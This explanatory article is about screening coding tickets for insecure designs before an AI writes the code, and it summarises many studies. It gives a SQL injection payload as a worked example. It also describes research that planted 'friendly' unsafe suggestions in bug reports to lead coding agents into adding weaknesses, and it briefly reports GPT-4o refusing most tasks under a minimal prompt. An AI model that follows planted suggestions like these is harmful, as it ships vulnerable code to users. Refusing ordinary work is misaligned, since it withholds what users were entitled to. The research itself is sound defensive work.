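# Screening Task Descriptions for Insecure Software Designs Before an AI Writes the Code

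## What is an insecure task description, and what would a screen do with it?

AI coding assistants are language models that write software from a *task description*, which is text in ordinary language that tells the model what to build. It may be one sentence typed into an editor, a ticket in a project tracker or a specification of several pages. The resulting code usually runs, but it is often open to attack. Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing such weaknesses, tested 11 new models on 80 tasks for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Across the more than 100 models it has tested so far, about 44% of tasks ended in code with a known vulnerability. The prompts contained no security guidance, and the company tested the models without the extra tools and human review that surround them in practice, according to its press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But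 Not Safer* (2026).

Most defences look for these weaknesses during or after code generation. But some weaknesses start in the task description, which can call for an unsafe design or leave out a protection the code will need. A *screen* reads the task description before the model generates any code and decides whether to flag it. It could be a classifier trained for the purpose or a *prompted reviewer*, which is a general language model instructed to do the job.

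### One request, from ticket to code

Suppose a company has a web page for its northern sales office, whose staff may see only northern customers. Somebody writes this ticket:

> Add a customer search to the northern office's page. Build the SQL by joining our query text with whatever the user types in the box, exactly as typed.

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. A developer passes the ticket to a coding model, along with the relevant project files, and the model does as the ticket says:

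```
sql = "SELECT name, phone FROM customers
       WHERE region = 'north' AND name = '" + typed + "'"
```

If a member of staff types Okafor, the database receives a sensible question:

```
SELECT name, phone FROM customers
WHERE region = 'north' AND name = 'Okafor'
```

The developer tries a few names, the right customers appear, and the feature goes live. Then somebody types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the box, and the database receives this:

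```
SELECT name, phone FROM customers
WHERE region = 'north' AND name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark after the x closes the name early, so the database reads the rest of the input as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition matches any row that is either a northern customer called x or a row for which "a" equals "a". The second test is true of every row, so the page now lists the customers of every region. This attack is called SQL injection. *CWE-89*, the entry for this weakness in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives a very similar example. Where a database server accepts several commands at once, an attacker can use the same flaw to append a command that deletes the data. The flaw also affects honest users, because the database reads the apostrophe in a search for O'Reilly as a closing quotation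 mark, which breaks the query.

The standard remedy is a parameterised query:

```
sql = "SELECT name, phone FROM customers
       WHERE region = 'north' AND name = ?"
run(sql, typed)
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value. The program fixes the whole command first and supplies the typed text separately, so the database treats that text only as data. Given the hostile input, the database looks for a northern customer whose name is literally `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on web security, lists this remedy first in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*.

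SQL parameters can stand for values, but not for table names, column names or sort direction. If a ticket lets users choose which column to sort by, the programmer has to assemble some of the SQL text, and OWASP advises matching the user's choice against a fixed list of permitted names. A screen that flagged every mention of building a query as text would wrongly flag that ticket.

In this example, the screen would sit between the ticket and the coding model. It would see the ticket and perhaps some project files, but no code. If it works, someone changes one sentence in the ticket and the vulnerable program is never written. Whether a flag should block the request, warn its author or trigger a rewrite is a separate question. Trying out the finished feature would probably not have revealed the problem, because the search does what its author wanted. A static analyser, which searches code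 for known weakness patterns without running it, might still have caught it.

Some assistants store a user's coding preferences and apply them in later sessions. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a filter that intercepts each preference before storage and uses a language model to identify which parts might lead to insecure code. A screen would run the same check on a ticket.

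### Required flaws, invited flaws and unmentioned safeguards

The ticket above contains a *required flaw*, a weakness that any code meeting the request must contain. A small change of wording can take a request out of this category. Without the words "exactly as typed", a programmer could escape the input, which means marking its quotation marks so that the database reads them as ordinary characters, and then join it to the query. That would satisfy the ticket and stop this attack, although OWASP strongly discourages relying on escaping and says it cannot guarantee that the method stops every injection.

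Here is the same feature with an *invited flaw*, a weakness that the request makes likely although a secure solution exists:

> Add a customer search with boxes for name, town and phone number. Build the WHERE clause as a string, with one condition for each box the user fills in. It's for Thursday's demo, so keep it simple.

A secure program can fully satisfy this description. It builds a string of conditions with question marks as placeholders and keeps the typed values in a separate list. But pasting the values straight into the string takes less code, and the mention of a demo gives the coding model a reason to do that.

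The last version has an *unmentioned safeguard*, a protection that the code needs and the request does not mention:

> Add a search box to the customers page. Staff type a name and see the matching customers.

This ticket leaves out things the code needs to be secure, though most people would call it perfectly good. The code needs a parameterised query, which current models will probably supply, since they passed 83% of the SQL injection tests in Veracode's 2026 results. The page also has to display the names it finds. If a stored name contains a script and the page prints it unaltered, the script runs in the browser of whoever did the search. This is cross-site scripting, and the average pass rate on tests for it was 15%. The code also needs the rule that northern staff see only northern customers. Neither a coding model nor a screen, however capable, could work that out from these two sentences.

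A model can quite consistently omit safeguards that the task description doesn't mention. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark task that asks for a JavaScript function to store user-provided values in a web server's response header. A line break inside such a value can let an attacker add headers, or even a second response. The specification mentions neither line breaks nor this attack, and all five programs that the model generated for it failed in the same way.

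How common is each kind in practice? The best available count comes from Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They audited 200 publicly deployed web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely, confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and sorted them by how each one arose. Their categories do not line up exactly with the three kinds of request, but they come close:

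- "Hidden security rules", where the code lacks a protection that the user never spelled out, account for 658 vulnerabilities, or 55.5%. These match unmentioned safeguards.
- "Demo-oriented design", where the application includes an insecure shortcut because it only had to look finished, accounts for 174, or 14.7%. This is a looser match for invited flaws, since the shortcut may have been the agent's idea and not the user's.
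- "Insecure instructions", where the specification contains an insecure requirement and the code follows it faithfully, account for 9, or 0.8%. These match required flaws.

The last figure is certainly too low. Deng and colleagues could find an insecure instruction only if it was in the project's files or a code comment referred to it, and most of what people type to an agent leaves no such trace. Even so, the gap between 9 and 658 is so wide that a screen recognising only required flaws would probably miss most vulnerabilities of this sort.

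A flag also means something different in each case. When a request requires the flaw, the flag is a claim about the request's text, which a competent reader can check without seeing any code. The request itself has to change, because a coding model can write secure code only by disobeying it.

With an invited flaw, the flag is a prediction about what some coding model will do. It may be right for one model and wrong for another, or right for one run and wrong for the next. Deng and colleagues re-ran 70 of the original tasks under eight set-ups, three times each, and 22% of the combinations of task and set-up produced the vulnerability in some runs but not in others. Anyone who wants to label such requests as secure or insecure has to generate code from them several times and then decide how high a failure rate is too high. Both the wording of the request and the choice of model affect the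 failure rate.

When a screen flags a ticket for not mentioning a safeguard, the flag means the ticket is incomplete. Nearly every ticket is incomplete in this sense, so the ticket's author would learn very little from the flag alone. To be useful, the screen would have to name the missing safeguard, which is closer to writing requirements than to sorting requests.

### Insecure requests and malicious ones

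This task is easy to confuse with the more familiar one of detecting people who want to do harm. *Guardrail models*, which developers train to label a language model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe, mostly serve that second purpose. They flag requests such as writing malware or breaking into somebody's account. The customer search ticket contains nothing like this, since its author wants staff to be able to find customers.

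Someone who writes an insecure request may be trying to improve security. Deng and colleagues found one such request in a CLAUDE.md file, where developers keep standing guidance for the coding agent Claude Code. It told the agent to "protect" a secret key for OpenAI's paid service with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each character with one a fixed distance along the alphabet, so that the team could safely publish the key with the code. The agent did so, and anyone who reads that code can reverse the cipher and use the key. An intent detector would correctly find that the writer meant to protect the key.

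Research on secure code generation often makes the same distinction between insecure and malicious requests. *GoodVibe* (2026) concerns ordinary prompts that do not mention security, and explicitly excludes deliberate requests for malicious code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that safety training aimed at harmful content does not carry over to writing secure code. There is therefore little reason to assume that a good detector of malicious intent will also catch insecure task descriptions. It may well also flag a security tester's request for a string that exploits SQL injection, although that request adds no weakness to any software.

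### Naming the weakness: CWE and "insecure design"

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that MITRE maintains, is the usual shared list for describing what is wrong with a request. Each type of weakness has a number. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. The catalogue held 968 entries when OWASP prepared its latest ranking, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which sorts 248 of them into ten broad categories.

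One of those categories is "insecure design", which OWASP introduced in 2021 and now ranks sixth. It covers systems designed without necessary security controls. *Insecure Design*, a web copy of OWASP's 2021 description, separates this from insecure implementation, where a programmer makes mistakes in carrying out a sound design, and notes that even flawless programming cannot fix a design that lacks a necessary control. The same reasoning fits required flaws, because if the ticket is the design, code that follows it perfectly is still vulnerable.

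OWASP's "Insecure Design" category is too narrow for a screen. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* lists its members, which include storing passwords as plain text, accepting uploads of dangerous file types, and enforcing security rules only in the user's browser. SQL injection is missing because OWASP puts it in a separate "injection" category, yet someone writing a ticket can ask for a design with an injection flaw as easily as one with any of these. A screen for insecure designs in the everyday sense therefore has to cover more than this category, and its designers would do better to specify their targets by CWE number.

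### How to score a screen

Suppose a screen reads 1,000 requests, of which 50 are insecure, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure requests | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable requests | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of insecure requests that the screen flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable requests that it flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that are insecure, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so a developer who looked into every flag would find nothing wrong roughly seven times out of ten. The *base rate* is the share of all incoming requests that are insecure, here 5%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so a screen can look accurate in a test with equal numbers of insecure and acceptable requests, yet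 annoy its users with false alarms when insecure requests are rare.

Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a request is flagged. Researchers often summarise these detectors by their *AUC*, the chance that a random insecure request scores higher than a random secure one. Suppose two insecure requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two secure requests score 0.6 and 0.2. The insecure request has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a cut-off, but the number of false alarms does, so AUC alone cannot be used to predict how many to expect in daily use.

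All of these numbers depend on which requests count as insecure. Veracode's 44% describes the code that models wrote for a chosen set of security-relevant tasks, so it is not a screen's base rate, which is the share of everyday requests with something wrong in them. That rate may be very low if only flaws that a request requires count, but it approaches 100% if every unmentioned safeguard counts. In the second case, a screen that flagged everything would have nearly perfect precision and still be useless.

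## How far does the wording of a request decide whether the code is secure?

Screening happens before the code is written, so it can predict a flaw only if something in the request is linked to that flaw. Some tasks may be risky however they are described, a vague description may leave the model to fill in missing details, and an explicit instruction may produce an unsafe design. Or the outcome may depend mostly on the model and on chance, in which case screening requests would be of little use. The evidence is mixed. The kind of task predicts a good deal about whether the code will be secure, while small changes in phrasing predict little. An explicit request for something unsafe can make that particular flaw much more likely, but it barely changes the chance that the code has at least one flaw.

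### Risky tasks

In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing*, Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026) looked for features of requests that are associated with insecure code. They took 148 requests from LLMSecEval, a public collection of programming tasks based on well-known security weaknesses. Five open models, which anyone can download and run, each answered every request five times, producing 3,700 programs in Python and C.

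Peng, Wang and Zhu scored the programs using metamorphic relations, an idea from software testing. A metamorphic relation states how the output should change when the input changes in a given way, so testers can use it even when nobody has written down the correct output. For SQL injection, the relation is that adding an always-true condition to a search term, as the attacker did in the customer search, must not return more rows than before. They wrote nine of these tests, covering weaknesses such as cross-site scripting, passwords written into the code, and buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each program without running it and judge which tests applied and whether the code would fail them.

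About 69% of the programs failed at least one test. For each request, the researchers counted how many of the nine tests at least one of its programs failed, and compared that count with the words in the request. The count had a correlation of 0.52 with database words such as "sql" and "query", and 0.43 with login words such as "password" and "session", where 0 means no linear link and 1 a perfect one. Database words appeared in 49% of the requests with four or more failed tests and in 3% of those with one or none. Requests for file uploads had the highest average count, 5.2 failed tests, because an upload feature has to check who the user is, where the file goes and what it contains. Yet general file words such as "open" and "path" had a correlation of 0.06, so a screen would have to recognise an upload feature and could not rely on vocabulary alone.

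These counts partly reflect how much a task involves. A feature with a database, a login and a web page can fail more of the nine tests than a function that does arithmetic. The requests based on SQL injection averaged 4.3 failed tests, yet only 11.5% of the programs that handled a database in a relevant way failed the SQL injection test itself. Many of the failures involved things around the database, such as its password. A high count therefore shows that a task needs several safeguards, which helps in deciding what to check, but it isn't evidence that the person who wrote the request made a mistake. Because every request in LLMSecEval comes from a scenario with a known weakness, the study also can't show how well these topics would separate risky requests from everyday ones.

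Findings also differ on which topics are risky. Models in Veracode's tests did far better on SQL injection than on cross-site scripting. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) reports the opposite order, with 85–90% of programs secure against cross-site scripting and 60–80% secure against SQL injection. The tasks and scoring methods differ, so a screen whose list of risky topics came from one of these studies might do badly by the other's standards.

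### Small changes of phrasing

In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) used the same collection to test phrasing directly. Their software split each of the 150 requests into grammatical phrases and deleted one phrase at a time, producing 4,320 variants for each of three programming languages. Three open models wrote code from the originals and the variants, and CodeQL, a static analyser, checked the results.

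Most deletions made little difference. In Python, the share of vulnerable programs rose from 41% for the original requests to 45% for the variants with one model, from 38% to 45% with another, and from 37% to 39% with the third. The programming language mattered far more. CodeQL found a weakness in about 41% of the Python programs, 9% of the Java programs and under 1% of the C programs. Tickets often omit the language because the project has already settled it, so a screen based only on the ticket would lack one of the best predictors in this study.

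The very low figure for C probably has a lot to do with CodeQL. Peng, Wang and Zhu's buffer overflow test is aimed mainly at C, and their judge found that 48% of the programs the test applied to would fail it. When they ran CodeQL on their 3,700 programs, it detected only three of the failures they were looking for. The two teams used different models and prepared the code differently, but a gap this large means that any figure for "insecure code" depends heavily on who or what checks the code.

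Cicalese and colleagues report that some deletions are dangerous. When a phrase was deleted from the sixth sentence of a request, every Python program from two of the three models was vulnerable. But these requests all had at least six sentences, and the researchers compared their variants with all the others, including variants of much shorter requests. The difference may therefore arise because long requests describe riskier programs. Settling this would require comparing each shortened request with its own original.

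### Does the risk come from the request or the model?

Peng, Wang and Zhu conclude that the request is the main cause of insecure code and that the choice of model matters less. All five models had the same result on 65.5% of requests. Every model failed on 94 of these, and no model failed on the other three. If their conclusion holds generally, one screen could serve many coding models.

However, some of this agreement is due to chance. A model counted as failing on a request if any of its five attempts contained a violation, so each model failed on roughly 85% of the requests. Five models failing independently at that rate would still all agree on between 40% and 50% of requests. The actual figure of 65.5% is clearly higher, so the request does matter, but that figure overstates its influence.

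The five models were also rather alike. All were small enough to run locally, and their overall failure rates ranged only from 65% to 74%. In *CIPHER*, a benchmark of cryptography tasks, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a much wider spread among seven models. The share of programs with a flaw ranged from 56% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports that different model versions often produce very similar patterns of vulnerabilities when given the same original user prompts.

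Even in Peng, Wang and Zhu's study, the models disagreed on 51 requests, about a third of the total. Qwen3-Coder failed on 49% of those requests and DeepSeek-Coder on 76.5%. When models disagree on a request, a screen that gives one answer per request must be wrong about at least one of them.

### Vague and contradictory requests

Most people who ask a model for code don't think about security, and they may not describe the feature well either. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, tested whether poor descriptions alone lead to insecure code. They designed 165 Python tasks, five for each of 33 weakness types, and wrote every task at four levels of quality. The best version is a precise specification. The second leaves a few edge cases open, and the third omits details such as data types and error handling. The worst gives only a general business aim and contradicts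 itself. All versions of a task are about the same length, and none mentions security or suggests an unsafe method, so the model introduces any flaw in the code without being asked to.

Ten models wrote the code, and an automated review based on expert checklists checked it for the weakness each task was meant to test. The table shows the percentage of working programs with a flaw for five of the eight families of weakness, and the average across all eight.

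| Family of weakness | Precise | Edge cases open | Details missing | Vague and contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 49.8 |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1 | 26.9 | 32.7 | 58.6 |
| Protection mechanisms, such as cryptography | 31.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Injection and related flaws | 31.3 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| Calculation errors | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
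| Average of all eight families | 18.6 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 33.8 |

Description quality clearly matters for access control and error handling. Who may see which record is a business rule, like the one about northern customers, and a model that hasn't been given the rule has to invent one. For injection, description quality made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the most direct way to write such code is already unsafe, and that a clear specification may even lead the model to write it that way.

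They describe a steady decline in security as descriptions get worse, but about 70% of the average increase in insecure code comes at the last step, where the requests start to contradict themselves. Ordinary tickets are probably closer to the two middle levels, where the average rises by less than two points. The rates also cover only programs that did what the task asked. Fewer programs did so when the description was poor, so the columns compare somewhat different sets of tasks.

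The team also paraphrased every request twice, once by changing words and sentence structure and once by reordering the information. The results barely changed. For access control at the worst level, the original wording led to flaws in 49.8% of programs, and the two paraphrases led to flaws in 49.8% and 53.0%. Together with the deletion experiment, this suggests that a screen should look for missing or conflicting information and pay little attention to style.

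### Requests that ask for something unsafe

CIPHER tests how much it matters when the request itself calls for a bad design. It uses 150 cryptography tasks, each written in three ways. The insecure wording includes bad advice that real developers give, such as turning off certificate validation "for compatibility", which stops a program from checking that it is talking to the right server. The neutral wording asks for production-ready code and gives no advice on security, while the secure wording spells out good practice and forbids known mistakes. Seven models answered every version five times, and GPT-4o looked for flaws in the code. The table gives the percentage of programs with at least one flaw under the neutral wording, then the change in percentage points under each of the other two.

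| Model | Neutral wording (%) | Change with insecure wording | Change with secure wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 71.3 | +13.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7 | +9.2 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | +8.3 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 76.1 | +5.6 | −2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7 | −7.8 | −7.2 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6 | −8.3 | +0.1 |
| All models | 74.2 | +2.7 | −2.5 |

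Across all models, results for the insecure and secure wordings differ by only about five percentage points. Three of the seven models did better with bad advice than with no advice. When the researchers checked 210 of the judge's verdicts by hand, about 86% were right. Manolov and colleagues argue that the judge's errors should affect all three wordings about equally. This is plausible, but the errors would still make a small difference hard to measure.

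The gap is small largely because the score counts any cryptographic flaw, so a program that validates certificates correctly still counts as flawed if it has a key written into the code. The judge also treated a missing security step as a flaw even when the request had not mentioned it, so the flaw rate was already very high with the neutral wording. The researchers report that the secure wording often removed the specific flaw it warned about but left others. Studies disagree about how much security instructions help in general, and in *Broken by Default* (2026) one such instruction lowered the average flaw rate by only four points.

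Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, found something similar with a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark has 2,700 prompts in nine languages. Half are risky, and the other half are the same requests with security guidance added. The risky prompts fall into three scenarios. Some are ambiguous, such as "implement a login API", and don't mention the protections the code needs. Others leave out the setting, such as whether an upload service will be open to the public. The rest request a function that conflicts with good security practice, such as storing credentials locally for convenience.

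Eight models answered each prompt five times, and human experts used static analysers and GPT-5 to help judge whether the code was vulnerable. Ambiguous requests led to vulnerable code 66% of the time and conflicting requests 52%, even though the problem is more visible in a conflicting request. Ma and colleagues suggest that an open conflict makes models more cautious, and the CIPHER results for GPT-5.1 Codex and Gemini would fit this. But the scenarios contain different tasks, and those in the conflicting requests may have been easier to code securely.

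Models sometimes change or remove the unsafe part of a request. Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, checked this by hand for 15 tasks from a collection designed to elicit vulnerable code. Some of the tasks explicitly call for an unsafe method, such as `eval()`, a Python function that runs whatever text it receives as code. GPT-4o changed or removed the unsafe part in 3 of the 15 tasks when its general instructions covered only style and format, and in 9 or 10 when they also asked for secure code. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 1 task with the style and format instructions, and in 3 or 4 when they also asked for secure code. The sample is small and both models are old, but the effect on GPT-4o is large.

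Those general instructions come from whoever set up the assistant, and a screen might never receive them. They can even determine whether the assistant returns a usable program. With a one-line instruction, GPT-4o returned no usable program for 338 of the 424 tasks in the full study, because it refused or answered in some other form. With instructions to return only code, that number fell to 44.

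Without security instructions, models probably follow most unsafe requests of this kind. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested six commercial models this way on Python tasks from the same collection, and their code was safe only 9.9% to 33.1% of the time.

### When the unsafe suggestion is a side remark

A request can also be mostly sound but contain one piece of bad advice. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, studied this with coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands on their own. The agents were asked to fix real bugs in open-source projects. The researchers added a friendly suggestion to each bug report that would introduce a particular weakness if followed. They counted an attack as successful only if the fix passed all the project's tests and contained that weakness.

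Most suggestions failed, with an average success rate between 9.7% and 14.7% depending on which of three agent frameworks ran the model. Some failed because the agent's fix didn't work, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the agent recognised the danger. Results also varied greatly with the type of weakness. A suggestion to log the values of variables "for better debugging", which exposes sensitive data, succeeded 40.7% of the time with GPT-5 mini in the OpenHands framework. With another model, Kimi-K2, the same kind of suggestion raised the rate of that weakness from 0.8% to 54.2%. Suggestions that led to running arbitrary text as code generally succeeded much less often. The researchers think this is because training has taught agents to avoid functions like `eval()`, whereas adding a log message looks like ordinary helpfulness.

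This effect is far larger than any in CIPHER, probably mainly because the two studies count different things. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* counts only the weakness that the suggestion describes, in code that would rarely have it otherwise. CIPHER checks for any of 58 flaws, and about three quarters of its programs have at least one. The request can therefore help a screen a great deal in predicting a specific flaw, but even an openly insecure instruction adds little when predicting whether the code will be free of flaws.

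Models most readily follow suggestions that look harmless, and a screen built on a similar model might well overlook the same suggestions. Some requests lead to unsafe code without giving any advice on method. In *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), for example, added usability requirements made a model stop using parameterised queries.

### Insecure requests and insecure outputs

Predicting whether a request is insecure is therefore different from predicting whether the resulting code will be insecure. A model may ignore bad advice and write safe code, or write unsafe code from a request with nothing wrong in it. All the studies above scored the models' output. None tested whether a reader could tell from the text alone that a request was insecure, although several sorted their requests in ways that could help test this.

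| Study | What differed between the requests | What the researchers counted in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Peng, Wang and Zhu | Topic and vocabulary | Failure of any of nine security tests |
| Cicalese and colleagues | One deleted phrase | Any weakness that CodeQL detected |
| Wang and colleagues | Precision and consistency | The weakness that the task was designed to test |
| Manolov and colleagues | Insecure, neutral or secure advice | Any cryptographic flaw |
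| Ma and colleagues | Ambiguity, missing context or conflict | Any vulnerability that experts confirmed |
| Urmi and colleagues | General instructions around the same task | Weaknesses in the code, and changes to unsafe parts of the request |
| *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* | An added unsafe suggestion | The suggested weakness, in a working fix |

A screen's measured performance can depend heavily on whether it is scored against the requests or the code. A hypothetical screen that flagged all of CIPHER's insecure wordings and nothing else would detect insecure requests with 100% recall and no false alarms. Scored against the code, the same screen would flag 35% of the cases that end in flawed code and 30% of those that end in clean code. That gives an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing, because the flaws in the code mostly had causes other than the wording.

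When a request requires a flaw, it is better to label the request than the code a model writes from it. A ticket to switch off certificate validation needs correcting even if the current model would leave validation on without saying so, because the next model might switch it off. The request's label also stays the same when the company changes its coding model.

When a request invites a flaw or doesn't mention a safeguard, the screen has to predict what the code will contain. It needs to predict a specific flaw, because a screen that always predicted "some flaw" would be right 74% of the time on CIPHER's neutral requests. A prediction such as "this upload feature will probably accept dangerous file types" can be tested against the code, and it gives the developer something to fix. But someone would have to measure the accuracy of such predictions again whenever the coding model or its general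 instructions changed.

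## How can a language model be set up to review a task description?

Software teams looked for security problems in written requirements long before language models wrote code. In one established method, threat modelling, engineers describe a planned system, work out who might attack it and how, and list the protections it needs. This takes time and expertise. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Incorporating Verification Standards for Security Requirements Generation from Functional Specifications* that many projects leave security requirements until the team has settled the main functions, or even until testing.

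Lian and colleagues describe an earlier classifier, by Riaz and colleagues, that picked out sentences with security implications in requirements documents. Templates then helped engineers turn those sentences into requirements, for instance that the system must log every time a given user performs a given action. A classifier like this could help a team find the tickets that deserve a closer look. But a screen has to distinguish a customer search ticket that asks for a parameterised query from one that asks for pasted text, and the classifier would probably mark both because both involve a database and customer records.

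### Deriving requirements from a security standard

Lian and colleagues built a system that writes the missing security requirements itself. It relies on OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a checklist with items such as a minimum password length of 12 characters. They used the 241 items that describe how software should behave.

The system takes one functional requirement at a time, a statement of what the software should do. A small search model, called a retriever, picks the five checklist items that seem most relevant. GPT-4 then compares the requirement with each item and either writes a specific security requirement or reports that the two don't match. The retriever needed special training because the link between a function and its protection can depend on a single word, as when "registration" implies rules about passwords. Few real examples of such links were available,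 so GPT-4 generated ten functional requirements for each checklist item, and a filter kept 1,536 of the resulting pairs.

The researchers tried the system on 323 real requirements from three projects. Software engineering students judged 214 sampled suggestions from the retriever and found 80.4% of them relevant, compared with 59.8% for the same retriever without the training. This measures precision, and nobody counted the relevant items the retriever left out. The students agreed only moderately before they discussed their answers, so judging relevance is hard for people too.

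The checklist made GPT-4's advice more specific. Without it, GPT-4 recommended encrypting data in response to three quite different requirements. But GPT-4 rarely used the option to say that an item didn't apply. It rejected at most 115 of 1,615 pairs, or about 7%, although the students found about 20% of their sample irrelevant. In one case, it turned a requirement about user accounts and sessions into a demand for a way to revoke digital certificates. A model that reviewed task descriptions this way would raise many false alarms.

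The retriever did worst on a smart-card specification, where only 70.3% of its suggestions were relevant. Many requirements in that specification refer to other sections, which the retriever did not have access to. Tickets often depend on other documents in the same way.

### What a prompted reviewer reads and asks

The reviewer described here is an illustration. It borrows from several published systems, none of which has all of its parts.

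The model first reads the ticket and anything the ticket refers to. It also needs context from the repository, such as which database library the project uses, how existing pages check permissions, and any rule about who may see which records. It needs a list of the feature's inputs and who controls each one, because a value that only an administrator can set is usually less dangerous than one that any visitor can type.

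The closest published system is BRACE, described in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. In BRACE, a language model reads only the coding task and predicts which weaknesses could arise in the code. *SEEK* (2026) likewise looks up security knowledge before code generation, and does not assume that developers know which weaknesses their requests might lead to.

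With the ticket and its context in hand, the illustrative reviewer would answer these questions in order:

1. What data enters the feature, and who controls it?
2. Where does that data end up, for example in a database command, a file path or a web page?
3. Does the request prescribe a method, and would every program that follows it be vulnerable?
4. If not, does the wording favour an insecure method, or does it leave out a protection that the code needs?
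5. What is the smallest change to the request that would remove the weakness and still give the author the feature?

A "yes" to the third question means that the task description requires the flaw. The fourth question distinguishes flaws that the description invites from safeguards that it doesn't mention. The reviewer then gives a structured answer for each weakness it finds, so that other software can process it.

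| Field | Purpose | Closest published version |
|---|---|---|
| CWE number | Identifies the weakness | BRACE asks for this |
| Trigger words | Show the author which part of the ticket to change | None; BRACE asks for a short reason |
| Kind of flaw | Separates required flaws, invited flaws and unmentioned safeguards | None |
| Confidence | Lets a team choose a cut-off | BRACE asks for a relevance score, but keeps it only for later analysis |
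| Proposed constraint | Gives the author or the coding model a sentence to add | Lian and colleagues generate similar requirements |

An ordinary program can check some of these fields. BRACE discards any CWE number not in its copy of the catalogue, removes duplicates, and replaces the model's description of each weakness with the official one. In the illustrative design, a program would also check that the trigger words appear in the ticket exactly as quoted, which would catch invented quotations.

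The confidence field is harder to get right. A confidence of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten findings with that score are correct, and there is little evidence on whether models' confidence scores are this accurate. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that security benchmarks typically record whether code is secure, but not how confident the model was.

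Another option is to run the reviewer several times and count how often it reports each weakness. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo, 2026) tested this idea on a related task, turning ten items from an international security standard into requirements for a particular system. The study collected 24 runs from four families of models. Together, the runs produced all 72 requirements that experts considered valid and 111 that they did not. A typical set-up found fewer than half of the valid ones.

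Ranking the requirements by how many runs had proposed them gave an AUC of about 0.82, against 0.70 for the best single set-up. Giving more weight to the more reliable models raised the AUC to 0.87. Counting runs might also work for flaws in tickets, but it would multiply the computation needed for each review, and a mistake that a model makes in every run would still score high.

### The customer search ticket under review

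Recall the ticket that tells the coding model to join the query text "with whatever the user types in the box, exactly as typed". A good answer from the reviewer might look like this (an invented example, not a model's output):

```
weakness:    CWE-89, SQL injection
trigger:     "joining our query text with whatever the user
             types in the box, exactly as typed"
kind:        required flaw
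confidence:  0.95
constraint:  Send the typed name to the database as a query
             parameter. Do not join it to the SQL text.
```

The constraint leaves the search feature intact but contradicts the ticket, so someone has to delete the original instruction. Otherwise the coding model would receive both sentences and could follow either one.

The reviewer should also report cross-site scripting, CWE-79, as an unmentioned safeguard, because the ticket doesn't say how the page should display stored names. The trigger field would be empty, since no words in the ticket caused the problem. If the repository context includes the rule that northern staff may see only northern customers, the reviewer can add a constraint that every search must apply that rule. Without that context, it could only guess the rule from the words "northern office's page".

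A constraint is more useful if someone can test it, and models do not reliably write testable ones. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the security requirements of a cyber range, a simulated environment for security training. The models had to fill in a fixed table that included a way to verify each requirement. The researchers merged the 84 resulting requirements into 27 by hand, and five experts rated them. The experts judged a requirement necessary in 98.5% of ratings but testable in only 44.4%. The constraint for the customer search could include a test that typing `x' OR 'a'='a` returns no customers unless one has that name.

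### Passing the predicted flaws to the coding model

A reviewer's predictions can also go directly to the coding model as warnings. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, using one model for both jobs. The model first reads a Python task and lists the five vulnerabilities most likely to arise in the code, each with a CWE number and a short description. For a task that deletes an image named in a web request, the list might include path traversal, where an attacker alters the file name to reach files elsewhere on the server. The model then receives the task again with this list and writes code that is supposed to avoid those vulnerabilities.

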